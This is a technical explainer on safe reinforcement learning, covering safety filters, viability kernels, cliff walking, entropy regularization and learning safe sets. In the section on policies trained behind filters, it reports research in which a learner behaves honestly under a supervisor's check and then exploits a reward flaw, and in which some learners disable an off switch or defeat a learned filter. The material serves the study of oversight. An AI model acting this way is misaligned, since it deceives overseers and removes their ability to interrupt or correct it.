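Projection changes the policy's choice least, but it can leave few safe actions for later steps. Coasting from (7, 3) takes the cart to (4, 3), where it must brake. Braking instead takes it to (5, 2), where it can still brake or coast. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that after a few unsafe proposals in a row, projection left very few safe actions to choose from.

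The forms of correction also need different amounts of computation. Replacement checks whether the one proposed action is safe, and it needs a backup action known to be safe. Masking checks every action, which is easy for the cart's three commands but hard when thrust can take any value. Projection solves an optimization problem at each step and needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for a list of unrelated commands.

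### Why checking one step ahead fails

The simplest check rejects an action only if it causes a crash on the next step. At (6, 3) this check accepts all three actions, because braking leads to (4, 2), coasting to (3, 3) and accelerating to (2, 4), and the cart has not hit the wall in any of these states. But only (4, 2) is viable. A cart that coasts to (3, 3) can at best reach (1, 2), where no action is safe.

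Across the cart's viable states, 30 state-action pairs are unviable, and a one-step check catches only eight of them. A two-step check still accepts coasting at (6, 3), because the cart survives at (1, 2) on the second step. A three-step check rejects it but still accepts accelerating from (10, 3), because that crash comes on the fourth step.

A filter can avoid this mistake without storing the whole kernel. It can simulate the proposed action followed by full braking and accept the action only if the cart stops in time. For the cart, this test accepts exactly the 90 viable pairs.

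Hunt and colleagues give a formula of this kind for a point moving towards a fixed obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, B the strongest braking, T the control interval and ε an allowance for error in the measured position. The filter accepts an acceleration a if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2vT).

The right-hand side, divided by 2B, is the distance the point covers while it holds acceleration a for one interval and then brakes to a stop. With v = 2, B = 1, T = 0.5 and ε = 0, the filter accepts full braking beyond 2 metres, coasting beyond 3 metres and an acceleration of 1 beyond 4.25 metres. The continuous cart needed the same distances with a half-second delay.

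A theorem prover can verify that a controller obeying this rule never reaches the obstacle. Hunt and colleagues used filters built from such proofs in four simulated environments where the learner received only images. An object detector supplied the positions, and the filters replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one. The learner entered no unsafe states in any environment.

### The Ball and Spaceship tasks

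Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, kept the one-step check but added a margin and learned the model from data. They had in mind systems such as data centre cooling, where operators have logs of past behaviour but no simple description of the controller that produced it.

Their filter watches a safety signal c, such as an object's position, that must stay below a limit C. It predicts the signal's next value as

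next c ≈ c + g(s) · a,

where g(s) estimates how strongly the action changes the signal in state s. A neural network with a single layer of ten hidden units computes g. Dalal and colleagues trained it on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, before reinforcement learning began.

The filter then makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the prediction within the limit. Because the prediction is linear in a, a short formula gives the answer:

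λ = max(0, (c + g · a − C) / (g · g)), corrected action = a − λg.

Suppose a ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball 0.1 before the policy can choose again, so g = 0.1. If the policy proposes a velocity of 1, the predicted position is 0.95, 0.05 past the limit. Then λ = 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the corrected velocity is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to the limit. The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for an object avoiding walls, since usually only one wall is closest.

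In the two Ball tasks, the policy commands the velocity of a ball that moves along a line one unit long or inside a cube with one-unit sides. The policy earns reward for keeping the ball near a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. An episode ends if the ball leaves the region, but the filter is meant to keep it at least 0.1 units inside the boundary.

In the two Spaceship tasks, the policy controls thrust and earns 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target. The ship flies either in a corridor between parallel walls one unit apart or in a diamond-shaped arena, and the episode ends if its bow touches a wall. The filter's margin is 0.05 units.

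Dalal and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm with the filter, with no protection, and with a penalty for entering a zone near the walls. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23 units, and ran ten random seeds per task. They ran an evaluation episode after each training episode and counted how many evaluation episodes ended at a boundary.

With the filter, no episodes ended in violations in any of the 40 runs. With the penalty, a substantial share did at every width, and no width was best for all the tasks. The filter also sped up learning. In the Spaceship tasks, only the filtered learner converged, because the others kept hitting walls before they found the target. The penalty helped in the Ball tasks but made the Spaceship results worse.

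The comparison is incomplete because Dalal and colleagues tuned the width of the penalty zone but not the size of the penalty, which they fixed at 1 point for Ball and 1,000 for Spaceship. According to penalty theory, the penalty must exceed a threshold set by the reward and the discount factor, so a larger one might have done better. The count of zero violations also excludes the 1,000 random episodes used to build each model, any of which could have ended in a violation.

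Dalal and colleagues also found that when they collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions improved but the filter protected the system less well. Prediction error on past data is therefore a poor way to judge such a filter.

### Why the margin matters more when the policy commands force

A ball whose velocity the policy sets directly can stop at its next command, so its safety margin only has to cover the distance it travels before then, plus any error in the model. A spaceship keeps moving after its thrusters reverse, so its margin has to cover the stopping distance too.

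Suppose a one-step filter for the grid cart rejects any action that would leave the cart at distance m or less, and brakes if it has to reject every action. To keep the cart safe from every viable starting state, m must equal the stopping distance at top speed, which is 1, 3 and 6 for top speeds of 2, 3 and 4, respectively. With a margin of 6, even a cart moving at speed 1 has to stop at distance 7, so most of the track is out of reach. If the policy chose the next speed directly, the cart would need no margin.

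A margin of 0.05 units lets the spaceship stop only from speeds below √(0.1A), where A is the strongest deceleration its thrusters can produce. This ignores drag, which shortens the stopping distance, and the control interval, which lengthens it. Although 0.05 was enough in both tasks, that result depends on those ships' speeds and thruster strength.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They limit their claim to physical systems whose actions have fairly short-term consequences, where changing one or a few actions can restore safety if the margin is reasonable. All four tasks were designed to meet that condition. The tasks show that a learned one-step filter can work when quick correction is possible, but not how many machines allow such correction or how a designer could find the right margin for an untested machine.

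In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) object that most systems don't respond linearly to commands and that some states have no safe action for the formula to find. Their filter replaces distance with a safety index that also depends on how fast the robot is approaching an obstacle. It tests candidate actions in a simulator, so it needs no equations of motion.

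With this filter, the learner had no violations in the Safety Gym benchmark and earned about 95% of the reward of leading safe learning methods. The proof covers robots that move on a flat surface and have known limits on their relative acceleration and turning rate. It also assumes that the simulator matches the real robot, which a benchmark cannot test when the simulator is the environment.

### Comparing the three forms on the same systems

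Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, and a drone flying in a vertical plane, which has six. They computed a set of states within which a controller can keep the system despite disturbances, and used the same set for all three methods. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each.

No filtered policy violated the safety limits. On the pendulum, most combinations earned almost the same reward, but rewards differed more on the drone. The table gives average rewards over 30 test flights for policies that learned from their own proposed actions, without a penalty for corrections. Values closer to zero are better. TD3 and PPO are standard learning algorithms, and PPO appears twice, once with continuous commands and once with a fixed list of commands.

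| Learner | No filter | Random safe action | Backup controller | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, fixed list | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Without a filter, continuous PPO and TD3 had violation rates of about 95%. Unfiltered PPO with a fixed list of commands had no violations in these flights and earned more reward than any of its filtered versions, so a filter doesn't always improve the final policy.

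Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average across the five algorithms, and they don't recommend projection unless the designer already has a suitable optimization problem to build on. Projection also intervened more often, changing 26% to 47% of actions for the three learners in the table, compared with 2% to 23% for replacement by a random safe action.

The ranking depends on the learning algorithm, though. Masking was the best form for TD3 and the worst for continuous PPO. Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking for continuous commands can only represent box-shaped sets of safe actions centred on the full range, which may have hurt its performance. Both tasks involve holding a system steady near one point. The researchers say that stronger claims about the best form need more research.

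### Filters that adapt or learn

A filter designed for the worst possible disturbance may block most of the policy's proposed actions. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, 2026) tested a less cautious filter on a small real drone in a narrowing canyon, where air reflected from the walls pushed the drone around.

The filter predicts the next disturbances from recent ones and allows for three standard deviations on either side of the predicted average. It accepts an action only if the drone would stay clear of the walls and could still return to its current state. Otherwise, a conventional controller takes over. Inside the canyon, the filter accepted 63.1% of the policy's actions on average, compared with 25.0% when it used fixed worst-case limits.

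In the earlier wind example, the continuous cart needed 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If the filter has recently measured a push of at most 0.1 instead of 0.5, it requires only about 2.2 metres of stopping distance. This gives the policy more freedom, but the cart will hit the wall if the stronger wind returns while it is using the extra space. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say their method doesn't natively handle abrupt disturbances, such as a person pushing the drone.

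They made five flights with each filter, too few to estimate the chance of a rare crash. They also trained the policy to imitate the backup controller rather than to maximize a reward. The experiment therefore shows that the filter intervenes less, but not whether the extra freedom leads to a better policy. They leave that question to future work.

When no model is available, the filter can be a neural network. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter for several two-armed robots using a Hamilton-Jacobi safety value. If the value of a proposed action is negative, the action is replaced with the output of a second network trained to maximize safety. They tested the filter in simulation on five robots and five tasks, with an obstacle in the path of a planner that did not account for it.

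| | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Filter, on robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| Filter, on a robot left out of training | 49.8% | 29.4% |

Despite the average improvement, the filter raised the collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0% for one robot left out of training. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining collision rates are high and that the filter offers no formal guarantee.

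The filter uses the discounted safety equation with γ = 0.9, the setting at which two of the cart's unviable states appear safe. The study doesn't measure how many of the collisions come from that flaw. Speed is another obstacle to using the filter on a real robot, because one evaluation takes about 73 milliseconds and the simulated robots choose an action every 40 milliseconds.

### What a policy learns behind a filter

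A policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it. Suppose the cart is at (1, 1), its reward is its speed, and the filter brakes whenever the policy proposes something unviable. Coasting and accelerating would both lead to a crash, so the filter replaces them with braking. All three proposals then end with the cart parked and a reward of 0, so training does not favor braking. If the designer removes the filter after training, a policy that picks at random among equally rewarded proposals will crash from this state two times in three.

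Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the effect on a policy depends on the learning algorithm. They extend the Markov decision process with a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the policy and the state. The rule can describe a safety filter, a human who interrupts the system, or a damaged motor. They then work out what several algorithms learn:

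- Q-learning updates its values using the best next action, even if something would modify that action. It converges to the policy that would be best without any modifications.
- Sarsa updates its values using one particular next action. If the learner draws that action from its own policy, a version called Virtual Sarsa, the result is the same as for Q-learning.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action the system actually executes. It allows for modifications in later steps but ignores them in the current one, and it may have no stable solution.
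- Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward. The best policy by that standard takes every modification into account, including ways to avoid triggering it.

They tested these predictions in an environment with a deliberately flawed reward. The policy chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before a real task, a supervisor checks what the policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the policy loses 3 points. In 10% of cases, the environment sends the policy to the task it didn't choose. The last column follows from these rules.

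| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm produced these policies in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by passing the check and then exploiting the flaw. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they leave the flaw visible to the supervisor. They also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a learner found inputs that defeated a learned filter.

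Ignoring modifications also has a drawback. In a second environment, a supervisor could interrupt the policy unless it first disabled an off switch. In a third, drinking whisky earned a small reward but made later actions partly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

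The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa require the learner to keep executing every action in every state. With a perfect filter, the cart never executes any of its 30 unviable state-action pairs, so a learner that records executed actions never updates its estimates for them. The proofs therefore apply better to occasional interruptions than to a filter that blocks every crash.

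If a policy might come to rely on the filter, the simplest solution is to leave the filter in place. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the safety guarantee holds only while the filter is between the policy and the system. With the filter in place, a policy that relies on it is still safe, although frequent corrections may interfere with the task.

The designer can also train the learner on the action it proposed, on the corrected action, or on its proposed action with a penalty whenever the filter intervenes. Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on the drone. The table shows how often a filter that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones still had to intervene after training.

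| Learner | Proposed action | Proposed action with a penalty | Corrected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 23% | 10% | 86% |
| PPO, fixed list | 2% | 0% | 82% |
| TD3 | 12% | 13% | 7% |
| SAC | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Training on corrected actions worked badly for PPO, which is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy. A random replacement may be an action that this policy would almost never take. TD3 and SAC can learn from other policies' actions and did not have this problem. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and training on corrected actions only with algorithms like TD3 and SAC.

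Choosing the size of this penalty is easier, at least in theory, than choosing a crash penalty. If the filter always makes the same correction in a given state, the policy can propose the corrected action itself and get the same result without the penalty. For a learner with exact values, any penalty above zero therefore makes relying on the filter worse than proposing the corrected action. At (1, 1), even a tiny penalty makes braking the best proposal.

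This argument doesn't hold exactly for learners with neural networks. The penalty more than halved interventions for continuous PPO but made no real difference for TD3 or SAC. Without the filter, a SAC policy that still needs correcting on 5% of its steps would take about 50 unsafe actions in 1,000 steps, and one may be enough to leave the viability kernel.

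## How far from failure a policy should stay

A crash penalty, a list of viable actions and a safety filter can each keep the braking cart inside its viability kernel. None of them determines how far the cart should stay from the kernel's edge, and the policy with the highest return often runs right along that edge.

Suppose the cart is at (7, 3), its reward is its speed, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best safe plan is to coast to (4, 3) and then brake until the cart stops one unit from the wall. This plan returns 5.61, but once the cart reaches (4, 3), braking is the only viable action for the next three steps. Braking from the start stops the cart at distance 4 and returns only 2.9.

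If the brake and motor always carry out the policy's commands, the faster plan is better. But if a fault replaces 1% of the commands with a random choice among the three actions, the cart leaves the kernel before it stops in about 2.3% of runs under the faster plan and about 0.7% under the cautious one. Researchers disagree on how much return a policy should give up for such a margin, and on whether to size the margin for typical noise or the worst possible noise.

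### The cliff-walking grid

The standard illustration is cliff walking, a small grid from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* reproduces it with four rows and twelve columns. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the goal in the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. The learner can move up, right, down or left. Each step gives a reward of −1, but a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. The episode ends only when the learner reaches the goal.

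The shortest route goes up one square, then right along the edge of the cliff, then down to the goal. It takes 13 steps and returns −13. A route along the top row takes 17 and returns −17. The learner has no momentum, so every square outside the cliff is viable. The squares beside the cliff differ from the rest only in having one fatal move.

The value of a square at the cliff's edge depends on what the learner does next. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, Jensen (2023) computes the values on a similar grid for two policies. Under a random policy, squares near the cliff have low values even when they are close to the goal, because the learner often falls. Under the optimal policy, every square has a high value.

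Q-learning and Sarsa make opposite choices here because they use different next actions to update their estimates Q(s, a). Both usually explore with an *ε-greedy* rule, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. After a step from s to s' that earns reward r, each method moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s', b), where the maximum is over all actions b.
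- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s', a'), where a' is the action the learner actually takes next.

Suppose the learner steps right along the edge, then makes a random move down and falls. Sarsa's target for the step right includes the value of that downward move, so its estimate for walking along the edge drops. Q-learning's target includes only the value of the best next move, so the fall lowers its estimate only for the downward move. Q-learning therefore learns the path along the edge, and Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

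With ε at 0.1, Sutton and Barto's plot shows Sarsa receiving a total reward of about −25 per episode during learning and Q-learning about −50, although Q-learning's path would return −13 without exploration. Falls account for most of the gap between −13 and −50. The path along the edge has eleven squares, including the start, where one of the four possible moves leads into the cliff. A learner that moves at random 10% of the time therefore has a 2.5% chance of falling at each square, and about a quarter of its attempts to cross end in a fall.

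The ranking reverses if the designer switches exploration off after training. A textbook chapter from the University of Queensland shows this with a smaller cliff, where the edge path takes seven steps and Sarsa's path takes nine. Sarsa earned more reward over 2,000 training episodes with ε at 0.2, but Q-learning earned more over the next 2,000, which had no random moves. Sarsa's policy still took the longer path to avoid accidents that could no longer happen.

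*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Sarsa also converges to the edge path if exploration instead fades to zero during training and the learner still tries every action often enough. This happens late in training. Walking one row further from the cliff adds only two steps, and a fall loses slightly more than 100 points, so by a rough calculation the edge is the better route only when ε is below about 1%.

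*On-Policy Learning* gives Sarsa's values for another grid, where going up from the first state leads towards danger and going right avoids it. With 20% exploration, the value is 9.27 for going right and 7.90 for going up. With 10% exploration, going up has the higher value, at 13.95 compared with 13.04 for going right.

Sarsa's margin thus suits the noise of its own exploration, which may be largely unrelated to the noise in a real actuator. Gymnasium's grid has an optional slippery version. According to EnvPool's *toy text* documentation, each command in that version moves the learner in the chosen direction or in one of the two directions at right angles to it, with a one-third chance of each. A learner that tries to move right along the edge therefore falls one time in three, whether or not it is exploring.

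Q-learning accounts for these slips because they are part of how the grid responds to a command. A policy can cross the slippery grid without ever falling. At the start it commands left, which can only leave the agent in place or move it up. On the squares above the cliff it commands up, which can only move the agent up or sideways. A designer who knows the actuator noise can therefore include it in the training environment and let the learner find a suitable margin, but noise missing from training needs another approach.

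### Counting viable actions

Heim and colleagues define the *safety measure* of a state s, Λ(s), as the number of viable actions in that state. If actions are continuous, Λ(s) is the volume of the set of viable actions, such as the width of the range of thrusts that keep a spaceship viable. When Λ(s) is low, the policy has to choose its action precisely.

The cart's measure is 2 at (2, 1), where it can brake or coast, and 1 at (6, 3), where it can only brake. Suppose the policy intends a viable action, but with probability ε a uniformly random action replaces it. The chance of leaving the kernel on that step is

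ε × (3 − Λ) / 3,

which is ε/3 at (2, 1) and 2ε/3 at (6, 3). Of the 40 viable states, 20 have a measure of 3, ten have a measure of 2 and ten have a measure of 1.

This margin differs from the Hamilton-Jacobi safety value, which measures how close the cart must come to the wall. From (10, 4), full braking stops the cart four units short of the wall, so the safety value is 4. But any other action there is fatal, so the safety measure is only 1. A cart parked at (1, 0) is much closer to the wall, with a safety value of 1, but has two viable actions.

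A designer can also set a minimum for the measure. Heim and colleagues define a *safe level set* as the states whose measure exceeds a chosen number λ, and suggest using such sets when the designer expects certain disturbances. Requiring all three of the cart's actions to be viable leaves 20 states and rules out speeds 3 and 4.

The measure covers only the next action. Both (10, 4) and (7, 4) have a measure of 1, but a cart that brakes from (10, 4) reaches (7, 3), where it has two viable actions, and has more choice after that. A cart that brakes from (7, 4) must keep braking until it stops. If a fault replaces 1% of commands at random, the cart leaves the kernel before stopping about 1.3% of the time from (10, 4) and 2.6% of the time from (7, 4).

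Massiani and colleagues make this criticism in *Viability of Future Actions*. They argue that adding up the measure along a policy's path still doesn't solve the problem, because a state with many viable actions scores well even if most of them lead to states with very few. They propose counting only the choices that the policy itself keeps using.

### Entropy regularization

The *entropy* of a policy in a state measures how random its choice of action is:

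H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a. A policy that always picks the same action has an entropy of 0, and one that picks evenly among n actions has an entropy of ln n.

*Entropy regularization* adds this number to the reward. The learner maximizes the expected discounted sum of r + αH, where the *temperature* α sets how strongly randomness is rewarded. Algorithms such as SAC use the entropy term mainly to encourage exploration during training. Massiani and colleagues study its effect on the trained policy.

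A policy that never leaves the kernel can choose only among viable actions, so its entropy in a state is at most ln Λ(s). For the cart, the bonus is at most 1.10α in a state with three viable actions, at most 0.69α in a state with two, and zero where only braking is viable. The policy therefore earns more by staying in states with more viable actions. Because the sum covers future steps, it also earns more by avoiding actions that lead to restricted states later.

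Suppose the cart at (7, 3) can take only viable actions and maximizes entropy alone, with a discount factor of 0.9. It brakes about 92% of the time, because coasting leads to the three states where only braking is viable. It would brake and coast equally often if only the measure of the current state mattered.

Adding the reward for speed creates a conflict between earning reward and staying far from the edge. Coasting first earns a return of 5.61, while the best plan that begins with braking earns 5.34. The policy mostly coasts at a low temperature and mostly brakes at a high one, so the temperature controls how far from the edge it stays.

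Massiani and colleagues prove that the total entropy of the best safe policy never falls as the temperature rises, but their evidence that such a policy fails less often when its actuators are noisy comes only from experiments. These experiments usually test the policy's *mode*, the version that always takes the most probable action. Designers often deploy this version after training.

### The fenced cliff, the pendulum and the hopper

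Their first environment adapts the cliff grid. Three squares in the middle of the bottom row are the cliff, and the right column is the target. Every action outside the target costs 1 point. A fence removes any action that would enter the cliff, so squares beside the cliff have three actions instead of four. The grid is small enough to compute the optimal policy directly.

As the temperature rises, the most likely path moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target. With entropy as the only goal, a policy that starts on the left heads for the top left corner and stays away from the target. The target would eventually offer more entropy, since all four actions are available there, but the path there crosses squares that offer less. The policy cannot fall on this grid, so the result shows that it avoids squares with fewer available actions, but not that it would avoid falling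 if there were noise.

They tested survival on two standard simulated machines, training SAC at ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 with 25 random seeds each. They added no noise during training, but in testing they added a random number between −ε and ε to every command. They ran each policy for 100 episodes per noise level and counted an episode as a success if the machine avoided failure. ε is the maximum size of the disturbance, not the probability of a random action.

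The pendulum starts upright and fails if it leans 90° or more, which ends the episode with a 90-point penalty. The reward encourages a lean of 40°, but the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum there, so the target lies outside the viability kernel. With the simulator's standard settings, the motor can hold a lean of at most about 24°. The policy determines how close to that limit the pendulum stays.

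| Temperature | Noise 0.8 | Noise 1.2 | Noise 1.6 | Noise 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 99% | 92% | 61% |

The motor's strongest command is 2, so noise of 2.0 can cancel it completely. Policies trained at higher temperatures stood closer to upright, which earned less reward but left more room to recover. The gain is large but stops at a temperature of about 0.9.

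The hopper is a one-legged robot with three motorized joints. It earns reward for moving forward and staying upright, and it fails if its posture leaves a permitted range. Massiani and colleagues give the penalty for failure as 500 in their text and 300 in their table of settings.

| Temperature | No noise | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 54% | 14% |
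| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of around 30 to 40 percentage points in many settings. Higher temperatures also led to a slower gait. Some runs produced hoppers that stood still and collected only the reward for staying upright. The table counts these hoppers as successes, so part of the improvement comes from policies that don't hop.

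G-learning, an earlier method, had a similar effect on the cliff grid. It discourages a policy from committing to particular actions while its value estimates are still noisy. In *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected-Sarsa, a version of Sarsa that averages over the possible next actions. It also converged faster to the correct values. This advantage applies during learning, but Massiani and colleagues want the margin to remain afterwards. They therefore advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters.

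### Why the penalty has to grow with the temperature

The policy can't enter the cliff on the fenced grid. Without the fence, only the penalty discourages it from doing so, and the entropy bonus counteracts the penalty by rewarding the policy for giving every action some probability, including the fatal ones.

Suppose a safe action and a fatal one are worth the same apart from a penalty of 10. The best policy at temperature α picks the fatal action with probability

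1 / (1 + e^(10/α)).

This probability is about 0.005% when the temperature α is 1, 12% when α is 5 and 27% when α is 10. A designer who doubles the temperature must also double the penalty to keep the probability constant. The general proof by Massiani and colleagues also gives a sufficient penalty that rises linearly with the temperature.

A large enough finite penalty still makes the mode safe. On the grid without a fence, the smallest penalty that did so increased with the temperature, and any fixed penalty was too small at a high enough temperature.

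Whether an episode continues after failure also matters. A learner that falls off this cliff can never leave, but all four actions remain available, so it keeps collecting the full entropy bonus. At the grid's discount factor of 0.95, that bonus can add up to about 28α. Ending the episode at failure removes the bonus, which acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. The pendulum and hopper episodes ended at failure, but the explicit penalty for failing was the same at every temperature. Keeping it fixed may have contributed to the poorer results at a temperature of 1.0, although Massiani and colleagues attribute the hopper's variation to runs that settled on poor solutions.

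### Average-case and worst-case margins

Entropy regularization gives an average-case margin. The policy tends to avoid states where a random error would probably cause failure, but it may still enter them if the reward is high enough. Massiani and colleagues describe this as a form of "expected" constraint tightening. Classical robust control and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead give a worst-case margin, which excludes every state from which noise within a set limit could force a failure.

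The designer might require the cart to survive any single wrong command at any time. The worst case is an acceleration when the policy meant to brake. The cart can survive this only from a state where accelerating is viable, and these are the 20 states with a safety measure of 3. Full braking from any of them leads to another of them, so the cart can keep its margin until the error comes. This guarantees that the cart can survive one error, but it limits the cart to speed 2 and doesn't cover a second error. For example, two wrong accelerations in a row from (4, 1) make the cart hit the wall.

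If the designer instead allows any number of wrong commands, no state is safe, because a motor that always accelerates will crash even a parked cart. Similarly, noise of 2.0 that always opposed the policy could push the pendulum off balance and then cancel every attempt to recover, so a worst-case calculation would classify every state as unsafe and couldn't help the designer choose between policies. Yet under random noise of that size, the policies trained at temperature 0.9 survived 66% of their episodes, which lasted at most 200 steps. A worst-case margin wastes performance when the noise it guards against is much worse than the noise that occurs.

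An average-case margin fails when errors are not random. The safety measure ranks (2, 1) as safer than (6, 3) because a random command is less likely to be fatal from (2, 1). If the motor jams and always accelerates, both states lead to failure. The pendulum and hopper tests used noise that was equally likely to push either way at every step, so the pushes tended to cancel out. A steady wind or a worn brake pushes the same way every time, and those tests provide no evidence about how the policies would perform under either.

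Computing a worst-case margin requires a model of the system and a limit on the noise. Reinforcement learning can produce such a margin without a model by training an adversary alongside the policy, but this takes specialized algorithms. Entropy regularization can produce a margin with standard algorithms, and the designer doesn't have to specify a limit on the noise. But there is no rule for turning a measured noise level or an acceptable failure rate into a temperature. Massiani and colleagues leave open which noise their policies can provably withstand, so for now a designer has to train at several temperatures and count the failures.

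## Whether a learner must fail to find out where failure lies

A designer who trains several policies and counts their failures only afterwards misses the failures that happened during training. A learner can crash thousands of times and still produce a policy that never crashes. Those crashes matter if the learner trains on a real machine.

A crash penalty tends to work well after training and badly during it, because it has no effect until the learner has crashed. Q-learning's final path on the cliff grid never goes over the edge, but about a quarter of its crossings end in a fall while it explores. A learner can also be safe during training and unsafe afterward. A cart that stays parked at distance 10 throughout training never crashes, but it learns nothing about the state (6, 3), where two of the three actions are fatal. A policy trained behind a perfect filter doesn't crash in training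 either, but it may crash without the filter.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that designers should set the cost budget to zero when a failure means a broken robot or a car accident, since any other number is an arbitrary choice of acceptable risk. That target applies to the policy at the end of training and doesn't prevent failures during training. *SB-TRPO* also finds that the violation cost learners must incur to make progress ranges from well below 1 in some tasks to about 17 in the hardest navigation tasks.

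### Why an untried action near the edge is a gamble

Suppose two tracks differ only in the position of the wall, which stands one unit further back on the second. The policy receives the cart's position as input, but not the wall's. Any step that the cart survives on the first track has the same result on the second, so a learner that has not yet crashed can't tell which track it is on.

If the cart is one unit from where the first wall would be, moving at speed 1, coasting is fatal on the first track and viable on the second. The learner's data are identical on both tracks, so even a better algorithm can't tell them apart. A learner that would coast on the second track would also coast on the first, and crash. A learner that must never crash has to avoid coasting on both, and so gives up part of the second track that it could have used safely.

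Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call it impossible without prior knowledge to guarantee that every visited state is safe, for example when safety can change abruptly from one state to the next. Wachi and Sui point out that a learner needs a starting point known to be safe to choose even its first action safely, and some regularity in where the dangers lie to infer whether the next one is safe.

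Partial knowledge reduces the number of crashes a learner needs. Of the cart's 150 state-action pairs, 30 hit the wall immediately. A learner with no prior knowledge has to try all 30 to classify every pair correctly, because it can't infer anything about one pair from a crash in another. If it knows that less distance, more speed and a harder push towards the wall never make the cart safer, as few as 11 crashes are enough. If it knows where the wall is and how the cart moves, it doesn't need to crash at all.

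### Learning the safe set from samples

Heim and colleagues built a learner that starts without a model of the motion or a list of failure states. For each state-action pair, it estimates the safety measure of the state that the action leads to. A measure of zero means the action is unviable.

The estimate takes the form of a *Gaussian process*, which gives every point an expected value and a standard deviation that expresses the uncertainty. The designer chooses how closely the values at two points are related, depending on the distance x between them. One common choice is the correlation

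k = exp(−x² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is a length scale. Suppose every value starts with an expectation of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An exact measurement y at one point changes the expectation at distance x to ky and the standard deviation to √(1 − k²). Half a length scale away, the estimate becomes 0.88y with a standard deviation of 0.47. Two length scales away, it is 0.14y with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the measurement has taught the learner almost nothing there. Heim and colleagues use a related correlation function.

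The learner repeats four steps:

1. It forms a *cautious set* of the actions whose measure very probably exceeds a chosen level.
2. It takes the action in this set with the greatest uncertainty. If the set is empty, it takes the action most likely to be safe.
3. If the system fails, it records a zero for that pair and restarts from a random state in the cautious set.
4. Otherwise, it records its current estimate of the new state's measure.

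For the fourth step it uses a larger *optimistic set*, which also includes actions that are less likely to be viable. If it counted only the cautious actions, it could record a zero for a viable action and never try that action again.

Only a failure supplies a true value, since every other recorded value is an estimate. The zeros spread backwards from the crashes. On the cart, all three actions at (1, 2) hit the wall, so that state's measure drops to zero. Braking at (3, 3) leads to (1, 2), so it gets a zero the next time the learner tries it. Heim and colleagues prove that the estimates for all unviable pairs of a finite system reach zero under unlimited random sampling. A learner that samples cautiously fails less often but loses this guarantee.

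On the hovering spaceship, the learner started with a deliberately bad estimate, in which most of the optimistic set lay outside the true viable set. After 250 samples the estimate was nearly correct, and about 20 samples (8%) had ended in a crash. On the simulated running leg, the learner started near a known gait, with correlations taken from a simulation whose spring was 20% too soft. After 500 samples it had found most of the viable set, and about 40 samples (again 8%) had ended in a fall.

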